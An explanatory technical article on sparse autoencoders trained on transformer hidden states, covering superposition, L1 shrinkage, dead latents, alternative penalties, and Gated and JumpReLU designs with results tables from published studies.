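# Sparse autoencoders on transformer activations: how architectures and activation functions compare at recovering usable features

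## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it is trained on hidden states

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a list of numbers from inside a larger network, rewrites it as a much longer list that is almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Researchers use SAEs to break the internal state of a language model into parts that a person might understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) established how SAEs are used on language models at about the same time. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, lists them for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss.

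### The parts of a transformer

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A vector is also an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and directions in that space can carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector for Rome (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*).

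Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both read the vector h at a token's position, compute something from it, and add the result back:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the modules have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which all components communicate.

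Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and the vector it adds is called the attention output. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The entries of the longer list, after the nonlinear function, are called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Its loss on a text is low if it gave high probability to the tokens that came next.

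"Hidden state" means any of these vectors, at one token and one place in the network. We write it as x and its number of entries as d. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the residual stream has d = 512.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to read a hidden state is to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts that make it fire, and see what they have in common. This may work where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, because that makes the neurons special directions. The residual stream has no such directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a space like this, one could apply a linear transformation to all the vectors, undo it in the weights that read them, and get an identical model with totally different coordinates.

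Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that neurons commonly mix unrelated things.

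The superposition hypothesis is a popular explanation for why a single neuron responds to many features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the model represents. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and these directions overlap a little, so the model can represent more features than it has dimensions. A single neuron then lies partly along many feature directions and responds to all of them.

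Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network. They generated artificial data with five features of differing importance, setting each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise to a random value between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the five values into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

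Rarity matters because the features' directions overlap. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature that is on at strength 1 makes each neighbour appear to be on at about 0.31. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove this small false signal, but it can't as easily correct the error when two overlapping features are on together. If each feature is independently zero 90% of the time, any given pair is on together in only one input out of a hundred.

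In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

None of this proves that language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding them does not prove that it occurs. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always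 guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which has the lower loss, even though no directions overlap.

### Why the dictionary has to be wide

Suppose that the hypothesis is at least roughly right. Then a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where b is a constant vector, each d_i is the direction of one feature, and f_i is the strength of that feature at this token. The sum is sparse, which means that nearly all the strengths are zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer the intuition: a whole dataset may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence contains very few of them.

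The set of directions is called the dictionary. If the model stores m features in d numbers and m is larger than d, a dictionary of d directions cannot have an entry for each feature. In the pentagon example, when the only active feature is the one whose direction lies 72 degrees from the horizontal axis, the hidden state is (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary of all five directions can describe this state as one entry at strength 1, whereas reading it along the two axes makes it look as if two features were active.

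A wide dictionary makes it ambiguous which directions a point is built from. The point (0.31, 0.95) is also 1.62 times the pentagon direction at 0 degrees plus 1.62 times the one at 144 degrees, and infinitely many other combinations give the same point. Preferring the sparsest combination resolves the ambiguity here, because only one combination has a single term. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases efficiently, so every practical method approximates.

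The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s, neuroscientists learned sparse codes for natural images and found that the learned features resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Signal-processing researchers developed ways to represent a signal as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These methods usually run a new search for each input, which Barez and colleagues note does not scale to modern language models. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through a trained encoder.

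### The equations and one training step

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state with d entries, z is the sparse code with M entries, and x̂ is the reconstruction. M is the width of the SAE, usually several times d. The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a learned centre point that the decoder later adds back. Row i of W_enc then acts as a detector. Its dot product with the centred hidden state, plus the i-th entry of b_enc, is the pre-activation u_i. The activation function σ sets most pre-activations to zero. In the simplest SAEs σ is ReLU, and much of the difference between later designs comes from what they use instead. Column i of W_dec is a direction, which the decoder scales by z_i and adds to the reconstruction. A latent is one coordinate of z together with its row of W_enc and its column of W_dec.

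Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction. S(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations' absolute values, as S(z). Some later designs enforce sparsity through σ and don't need this term.

Reconstruction alone would be too easy a goal. An SAE with two latents for every coordinate of x, one firing on positive values and the other on negative values, can copy every hidden state perfectly. But it would have about d active latents per token, and they would only restate the original coordinates.

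To train an SAE, the researcher runs text through the language model, keeping its weights frozen, and records the hidden state at one chosen place for every token. The encoder turns a batch of these vectors into codes, and the decoder turns the codes into reconstructions. The training program computes the loss, adjusts the two matrices and two bias vectors slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion hidden states from their 512 neurons. They tried widths from 512 to 131,072 latents and did most of their detailed analysis on an SAE with 4,096.

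The SAE is trained without labels for the concepts it should find, and this loss does not depend on how the language model later uses the hidden state. Bricken and colleagues saw this independence as an advantage because they could then check latents after training by their effects on the model's output.

### Measuring a trained autoencoder

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of non-zero latents per token. TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents in advance. According to Barez and colleagues, papers commonly report 32 to 150 active latents for these SAEs, out of dictionaries with many thousands of entries.

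For accuracy there are two measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean hidden state. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than outputting the mean every time. The other measure looks at consequences. The researcher runs the language model again, puts x̂ in the place of x, lets the remaining layers carry on from there, and records how much the model's loss rises. The two can disagree. An error that is small as a distance may lie along a direction on which later layers depend heavily, and a bigger error may lie where it hardly affects them.

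Neither accuracy measure is very informative without L0, because allowing more latents to fire generally makes reconstruction easier. A fair comparison of two architectures therefore uses the same L0 for both, or plots accuracy for each across a range of L0 values.

Width can also be misleading because some latents may be dead, meaning that they never or almost never fire. Barez and colleagues mention a firing rate below 0.01% as one possible cut-off and report that dead latents can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE. Latents can die because of unlucky starting weights or a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training. Once a latent stops firing, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and receives little training signal. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match hidden states that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

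### Latents are not features

Many researchers, including Bricken and colleagues, call the coordinates of z "features". The term is convenient but risky, because it assumes the result that researchers hope to get from the SAE. These coordinates, or latents, are part of the SAE, and an SAE of width 16,384 has 16,384 of them whatever the language model represents. A feature belongs to the language model, and the claim that a given feature exists needs evidence. A latent may match one feature, cover only part of one, blend several, or match none.

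Cunningham and colleagues assume that unknown "network features" g_j generate the hidden states, and they train a dictionary of directions f_k in the hope that every g_j has some f_k close to it. A trained SAE's low loss does not show that this has happened, because the loss contains only x, x̂ and z.

Features are also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not fully happy with any. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If features must be concepts that people understand, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have not discovered. The definition they worked with counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, which they admitted is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really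 composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

### Recovery, interpretability and usefulness

An SAE can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it matters which success a given experiment measures.

Recovery means that the dictionary contains the directions the model really uses. Formally, Barez and colleagues say that if a true dictionary and true sparse strengths generated the hidden states, training should ideally find both, apart from the order and scale of the entries. With a real language model, nobody has the true dictionary to compare against. Also, when the true directions overlap strongly, different sparse combinations can produce the same hidden state, so the data may not determine a unique answer.

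A latent is interpretable if a person, or a language model standing in for one, can describe when it fires and use the description to predict its firing on new text. An interpretable latent doesn't always recover a real feature, since one that fires only on Korean text is easy to describe even if the model makes no use of its direction. A real feature may also have no description that anyone would recognise. Elhage and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, might use before any chemist understood it.

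An SAE is useful if it helps someone do a task better than a simpler method would. The task might be detecting a concept in a text, steering a model's output, or finding out what a model represents. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for than at acting on concepts already chosen.

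## How the L1 penalty selects latents and shrinks their activations

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but gradient descent can't minimise this count if it is used as the sparsity penalty S(z) in an SAE's loss. Gradient descent adjusts each of the SAE's weights according to how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly, and a slight change almost never alters the count. If a latent's activation falls from 0.40 to 0.39, the count stays the same, so its gradient is zero. When the activation reaches zero, the count drops by one and has no gradient at that point.

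Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which with ReLU is proportional to the sum of the activations. The sum has a slope of 1 for every active latent, so the penalty pushes an activation of 0.01 towards zero as hard as an activation of 10. A penalty on squared activations would push less as an activation approached zero, leaving many tiny nonzero values. ReLU sets the activation to exactly zero whenever the pre-activation is negative.

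*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes L1 as the convex relaxation of the count of nonzero activations. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search can't get stuck at a worse one. With the dictionary held fixed, finding the code under an L1 penalty is the Lasso, a well-studied statistical problem.

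The L1 norm and the number of active latents are often lowest for the same code. In the pentagon example, describing the hidden state with one direction gives an L1 norm of 1, and describing it with two gives 1.62 + 1.62 = 3.24. But ten latents at 0.1 have the same L1 norm as one latent at 1. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) found an effect of this in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits, where a penalty based on the logarithm produced a clear gap between active and inactive units and L1 did not.

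### Shrinkage in one dimension

L1 also has a side effect on the latents that stay on. Suppose that the hidden state is a single number x, the size of one feature, and that the decoder direction is 1, so the reconstruction is just the latent's activation a. The loss is

(x − a)² + λa, with a ≥ 0

Its derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, that value is negative and ReLU rules it out, so the lowest loss is at a = 0. Hence

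a = max(0, x − λ/2)

With λ = 1, the SAE records a feature of size 3 as 2.5. This gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a total loss of 2.75, whereas recording the full 3 would give no error but a penalty of 3. The SAE drops a feature of size 0.4, because ignoring it gives a loss of only 0.16, while recording it exactly would give 0.4. Every surviving feature shrinks by the same 0.5, so weaker features lose a larger share of their size. A feature of size 3 loses a sixth, and one of size 0.6 loses five sixths.

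λ/2 is both the threshold a latent must exceed to fire and the amount subtracted from its activation when it does. Removing noise of up to 0.5 therefore also takes 0.5 off every genuine activation, and lowering λ to restore the activations lets the noise back in. Later designs separate selection from shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses separate computations for which latents fire and how strongly they fire, and *Jumping Ahead* (2024) returns to penalising the number of active latents, with a learned firing threshold.

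Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same kind of formula and then looked for shrinkage in practice. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M and compared the lengths of the reconstructions with those of the original hidden states. The reconstructions were on average 84 to 89% as long as the originals in the first five layers and almost full length in the last.

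Shrinkage accounts for only part of the missing length, since a reconstruction that leaves out some features will also be too short. Wright and Sharkey's repair gives a rough idea of how much is shrinkage. They gave each latent a scaling factor and froze the encoder, so that the same latents still fired on the same tokens. They then trained the scaling factors and the decoder without any penalty. The reconstructions in the first five layers grew to between 92 and 98% of full length, which closed roughly half to four fifths of the gap. The squared error fell by 9%. Putting an SAE's output into the language model raises the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss), and the repair removed 24% of that rise. When they trained the encoder too, sparsity got drastically worse, as expected without a penalty to maintain it.

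In the repair, weakly firing latents needed the largest proportional corrections, as the formula predicts. But Wright and Sharkey also found that frequent latents needed larger corrections than rare ones, which the formula can't explain because it has no term for how often a feature occurs. A model of one latent in one dimension is evidently too simple to describe thousands of overlapping latents.

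To test for shrinkage, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the set of active latents fixed for each token and searched for the activation sizes that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best sizes were larger on average than the encoder's. For TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, they were not. Correcting the sizes closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two designs, so the rest must come from which latents fire or from the directions they learned.

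Because the L1 penalty shrinks activations, an L1-trained latent's activation is a biased measure of how strongly a feature is present, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) measured a loss of up to about 25% in magnitude on Pythia-70M at an L0 of 22.

### Why the decoder's lengths matter

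The derivation assumed a decoder direction of length 1. Without some such restriction, the L1 penalty would not enforce sparsity. Dividing a latent's encoder row and bias by 100 and multiplying its decoder column by 100 leaves the reconstruction unchanged for every hidden state but makes the latent's L1 penalty 100 times smaller. Training would move toward this kind of rescaling because it lowers the loss, and could keep doing so without switching off any latent.

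Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder column at length 1. They first rescaled the columns after each training step, but the rescaling interfered with their optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Part of each gradient went into changing a column's length, and the rescaling then undid that change. They got a small but real reduction in loss by removing the part of the gradient that pointed along the column before taking each step.

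The April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, replaced the restriction with a different penalty:

λ Σ z_i ‖W_dec,i‖

where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of column i. Shrinking z_i by a factor of 100 and lengthening the column by the same factor now leaves the penalty unchanged, so the columns can have any length. The team considered this the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, one can rescale every column to length 1 and adjust the encoder to match, which gives an SAE with identical outputs.

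The scale of the hidden states also matters, because the threshold λ/2 is in the same units as the activations. A λ that removes only noise in one model may remove nearly everything in another whose hidden states are ten times shorter. Anthropic therefore multiplied each dataset by a constant that made the average length of its vectors equal to the square root of their dimension.

### What happens as the penalty rises

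The same notes give results for SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained with three values of λ. The table shows two of the places in the model where the team trained them. The average activation of an active latent is the L1 norm divided by L0. Loss recovered is normally scaled so that 1 means the language model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original hidden state, and 0 means it predicts no better than with a vector of zeros.

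| Hidden state | λ | L0 | Average size of an active latent | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of a one-layer model | 2 | 99.6 | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.983 |
| MLP of a one-layer model | 5 | 38.7 | 0.30 | 0.066 | 0.964 |
| MLP of a one-layer model | 10 | 20.1 | 0.35 | 0.131 | 0.914 |
| Residual stream of a four-layer model | 2 | 81.6 | 0.37 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| Residual stream of a four-layer model | 5 | 33.2 | 0.58 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
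| Residual stream of a four-layer model | 10 | 8.7 | 1.44 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active latents by a factor of five in one case and nine in the other, and more than doubled the error in both. Although a higher λ shrinks each activation more, the average strength of the active latents rose because the weak activations disappeared. The figures for loss recovered somewhat overstate how well the SAEs perform because, as Gao and colleagues note, setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

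A stronger penalty also makes the latents coarser by favoring ones that merge features. Suppose two features point at right angles and occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents have a total L1 norm of 2, while one latent pointing halfway between the two features reproduces the same hidden state with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The merged latent gives the wrong reconstruction when only one feature occurs, but as λ rises, the reduction in the L1 penalty can outweigh more of this error.

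The L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so a researcher who wants an L0 of 50 has to find the right λ by trial and error. L0 can also change a lot while the loss hardly changes. Anthropic reported cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

### Dead latents and how to revive them

The L1 penalty pushes a latent's activation toward zero on every token where it fires. If the latent's direction is useful, the reconstruction loss counteracts this push, because switching the latent off would raise the reconstruction error. Early in training, most directions are close to random and reduce the error very little, so the penalty can drive a latent's pre-activation below zero on every token. ReLU is flat there, so no gradient reaches the latent's weights and it stays off. A higher λ makes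 this more likely.

In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, one group of nearly dead latents fired on only about one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. The February instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that these latents' encoder rows all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder directions looked random. The shared encoder direction read from neurons that are weakly active on almost all text, so it acted as an additional negative bias. The team concluded that L1 had suppressed the latents before they learned to represent anything useful.

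Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents, a procedure called resampling. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they reset every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew a hidden state from a sample of 819,200, with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on that state, which favored badly reconstructed states. They scaled the chosen state to length 1 and used it as the latent's decoder direction. They gave the encoder row the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero. Because the row was short, the revived latent fired only weakly at first and disturbed the others little. Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that seemed interpretable, but it caused sudden spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training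 diverge.

A second remedy, ghost gradients, sends an artificial training signal to dead latents. It helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in Anthropic's first experiments on larger ones. By April 2024 the team had dropped both remedies. It instead raised λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, which gave the latents time to learn useful directions, and initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Together with the new penalty, these changes left fewer than 1% of latents dead.

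Chaudhry and colleagues have more recently argued that dead latents have a more basic cause than poor initialization. When dictionary directions overlap strongly, a tiny change in the hidden state can change which latents the best L1 code uses, and an encoder with a single linear layer can't reproduce these abrupt changes. They reduce the L1 penalty on recently active latents, raise it on the others, and add a small penalty on squared activations for stability. On Llama 3.1 8B, at an L0 of about 128, 39% of their latents were dead, compared with 80% for a TopK SAE. However, they trained the TopK SAE without the extra loss that its developers use to prevent dead latents, which put it at a disadvantage. Their own SAE also reconstructed activations much less well, with an explained variance of 0.47 compared with 0.66 for TopK, and they did not test whether its latents were interpretable.

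### Penalties with a different shape

If L1's fault is that it keeps pushing on strong activations, one could keep the penalty and change its shape, so that it is steep near zero and flat further out. In early 2024 Anthropic tried

(A/B) tanh(Bz)

for each latent, where A sets the slope at zero and B sets how soon the curve flattens. With A = B = 1, the one-dimensional problem now has nearly the ideal solution: the SAE records a feature of size 3 as about 2.995, and a feature of size 0.4 still vanishes.

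SAEs trained with the tanh penalty recovered more of the language model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced the problem to latents that fired very often, the most frequent of them on more than 10% of tokens. Even a strong tanh penalty failed to remove these latents, which it should have done if L1's pressure on strong activations had been keeping them in check. The team varied A, B and the architecture without success, then abandoned the tanh penalty.

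Later in 2024, Anthropic tested Gated and TopK SAEs, which also avoid shrinkage, and found many frequently firing latents there too. At high L0 these latents seemed largely uninterpretable. In sparser SAEs they did not seem to be a problem, and when the researchers scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, they saw no difference in quality between the designs. Anthropic concluded that the tanh penalty might not have been as bad as it had thought. Its *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) described a training method that uses a tanh penalty again, this time with a JumpReLU activation function and a small extra loss that keeps a gradient flowing to inactive latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) goes further and defends latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

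Karvonen, Wright and colleagues changed the shape gradually. Their method, p-annealing, uses the penalty

λ Σ z_i^p

and lowers p during training. At p = 1 this is L1. As p approaches 0, every positive activation costs nearly the same, so the sum approaches the count. At p = 0.2, where they stopped, an activation of 3 costs 1.25 and one of 0.4 costs 0.83, instead of 3 and 0.4. A penalty with p below 1 is not convex, and in their first experiments training that began with a low p tended to get stuck in poor solutions. They therefore started with L1 and lowered p only after some time, adjusting λ at each step so that the total penalty on recent batches stayed the same.

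They tested p-annealing on small transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. These models represent the state of the board, so researchers can list in advance some features that an SAE should find, such as a knight on f3. For each feature, the test finds the latent that detects it best and scores that latent's accuracy. Coverage is the average of these scores. SAEs trained with p-annealing had better coverage than SAEs trained with plain L1, and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per pass. The Gated SAEs sometimes recovered more of the model's loss. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found a similar split on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Gated SAEs recovered more loss, and p-annealed SAEs did better on a test for absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one also encodes its feature.

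An SAE can therefore have a better curve of accuracy against L0 without having better latents, and SAEs with the same curve can differ in the quality of their latents. In the board-game experiments, SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the wider ones had better coverage. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every hidden state perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but nobody would learn anything about the language model from it.

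## Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders: separating whether a latent fires from how strongly

A ReLU latent fires when its input exceeds a threshold, and its activation is the amount by which the input exceeds that threshold. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs use one quantity to detect a feature and another to measure its size.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024 preprint) illustrates the benefit of this separation with an invented feature that is on half the time. When the feature is on, the encoder direction picks up a value around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is off, the direction still picks up noise from overlapping features, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU with its threshold at 0 measures the feature correctly but fires on half the tokens where the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts these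 false alarms to about 16% and misses the feature only about 2% of the time. But the ReLU now outputs the distance above 1, so values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 become 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Doubling the output corrects the middle value but turns the other two into 1 and 3. An encoder that fires only above 1 but still measures from 0 keeps the low false-alarm rate and gets all three values right.

This example offers an intuition, not a finding. Real features are active far less than half the time, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not check the example against a real model.

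### The Gated SAE

A Gated SAE has two encoder paths:

u_gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

u_mag = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

z_i = ReLU(u_mag,i) if u_gate,i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate path determines which latents fire, and the magnitude path determines how strongly. Each row of W_mag is the corresponding row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive factor, e^(r_i), so both paths use the same direction for each latent and differ only in scale and bias. This adds two parameters per latent, whereas two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE 50% larger.

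Training needs more care. One might put the L1 penalty on the gate's output, but that output is either 0 or 1 and has no slope, so no gradient would reach the gate's weights. The penalty therefore acts on the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. By itself it would only push those pre-activations down, with nothing to push them up when a latent is needed. A third term in the loss supplies the missing push:

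L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(u_gate,i) + ‖x − x̂_aux‖²

Here x̂_aux is a second reconstruction that the decoder builds from ReLU(u_gate) instead of z. Because the gate's values must reconstruct the hidden state, the gate learns to open for latents that help. L1 shrinks these values, but they don't enter the main reconstruction x̂. Training treats the decoder as fixed in the third term so the decoder doesn't adapt to the shrunken values.

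Rajamanoharan and colleagues varied these parts on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. Letting the third term update the decoder gave worse reconstructions at a given L0. Removing the scale factor r_i hurt slightly, as did giving the two paths fully separate weights, even though that makes the encoder more flexible. They did not report what happens without the third term. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) later removed it from a signed version of the design in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. This left 98% of latents dead and about two active per token, and loss recovered fell to 0.27.

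Gated SAEs can work well without a frozen decoder. *Jumping Ahead* combined the Gated design with Anthropic's length-weighted L1 penalty and let the third loss term update the decoder. These SAEs traded sparsity against accuracy about as well as the original version, and they didn't need resampling to keep latents alive. With the original loss, about 40% of latents at one layer of Gemma 2 9B died despite resampling.

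### How much the gate improves reconstruction

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with L1-trained ReLU SAEs on the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents because a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation per training step. Gated SAEs did better at every site in Pythia-2.8B and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B. The table pairs runs from layer 20 of Gemma-7B that recovered nearly the same share of the model's loss. The Gated SAEs had 131,072 latents and the ReLU SAEs had 196,608.

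| Hidden state | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | ReLU | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.1% | 0.487 |
| MLP output | ReLU | 56.8 | 87.2% | 0.019 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.8% | 0.018 |
| Attention output | ReLU | 32.6 | 86.0% | 0.004 |
| Attention output | Gated | 14.8 | 85.9% | 0.004 |

At all three sites, the Gated SAE used fewer than half as many active latents. Loss recovered again overstates how well the residual-stream SAEs perform. They have the highest percentages on this metric but raise the model's loss by far the most.

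The gate removed shrinkage, as intended. In the residual-stream pair, the ReLU SAE's reconstructions were about 12% too small, while the Gated SAE's were within 1% of the right size. But removing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's activation, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. So the Gated SAE must also have learned better directions.

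Those better directions seem to lie more in the encoder than in the dictionary. To test the dictionaries alone, the researchers discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to find a sparse code for each hidden state. Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best ReLU dictionary, from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one. This matters for recovery because the dictionary should contain the model's features. Gated SAEs halved L0 at the same accuracy, but their dictionaries were only marginally better.

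There are other reasons to discount the gap a little. ReLU SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly, which raise L0 and contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that deleting those weak activations after training might close part of the gap. They also worry that, because the language model contains no sudden jumps, an encoder whose gate has them could reconstruct hidden states in ways the model could not use. Gated SAEs performed well on text they had not trained on, which is evidence against simple overfitting, but we can't tell from that test whether the latents play any part in the model's computation.

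### JumpReLU

Because a Gated SAE's two paths share their directions, a single path can replace them. The gate opens when w·x + b_gate > 0, where w is the latent's gate row and x is already centred. Multiplying by e^r and adding b_mag − e^r b_gate to both sides turns this into

u_mag > b_mag − e^r b_gate

The right-hand side is a constant, so the gate is just a threshold on the magnitude path's own pre-activation. With r = 0, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −1, for example, the latent fires when w·x exceeds 1 and outputs w·x. The activation function that does this is called JumpReLU:

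JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own positive threshold θ. A trained Gated SAE with shared weights is therefore a JumpReLU SAE in the sense that both compute the same kind of function, and *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post announcing the newer design, notes that it should run in existing Gated code. The designs differ in training. *Jumping Ahead* drops the L1 penalty and the extra reconstruction and penalises the number of active latents directly:

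L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents with u_i > θ_i)

This penalty has zero gradient with respect to the encoder and decoder weights, so only the reconstruction loss trains them. The penalty increases sparsity only by changing the thresholds. It is the same for every active latent, however large the activation, so it does not shrink activations.

The threshold θ is hard to train because it has no useful gradient, for the same reason that the count of active latents has none. On nearly every token, a slight increase in θ changes nothing, and on the rare token where it switches the latent off, the loss jumps.

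The average loss over all tokens does change smoothly, because a higher threshold switches the latent off on a slightly larger share of them. *Jumping Ahead* derives the slope of this average:

slope = (E − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many tokens a small change in θ would affect. E is the average increase in squared error when the latent switches off on such a token, and λ is the penalty saved. If E is less than λ, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises θ; if E is greater, it lowers θ.

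With one feature and a decoder direction of length 1, switching off a latent of size θ adds θ² to the reconstruction error, so the threshold settles where θ² = λ. For λ = 1, the SAE drops features smaller than 1 and keeps a feature of size 3 at 3, whereas the L1 penalty would shrink it to 2.5.

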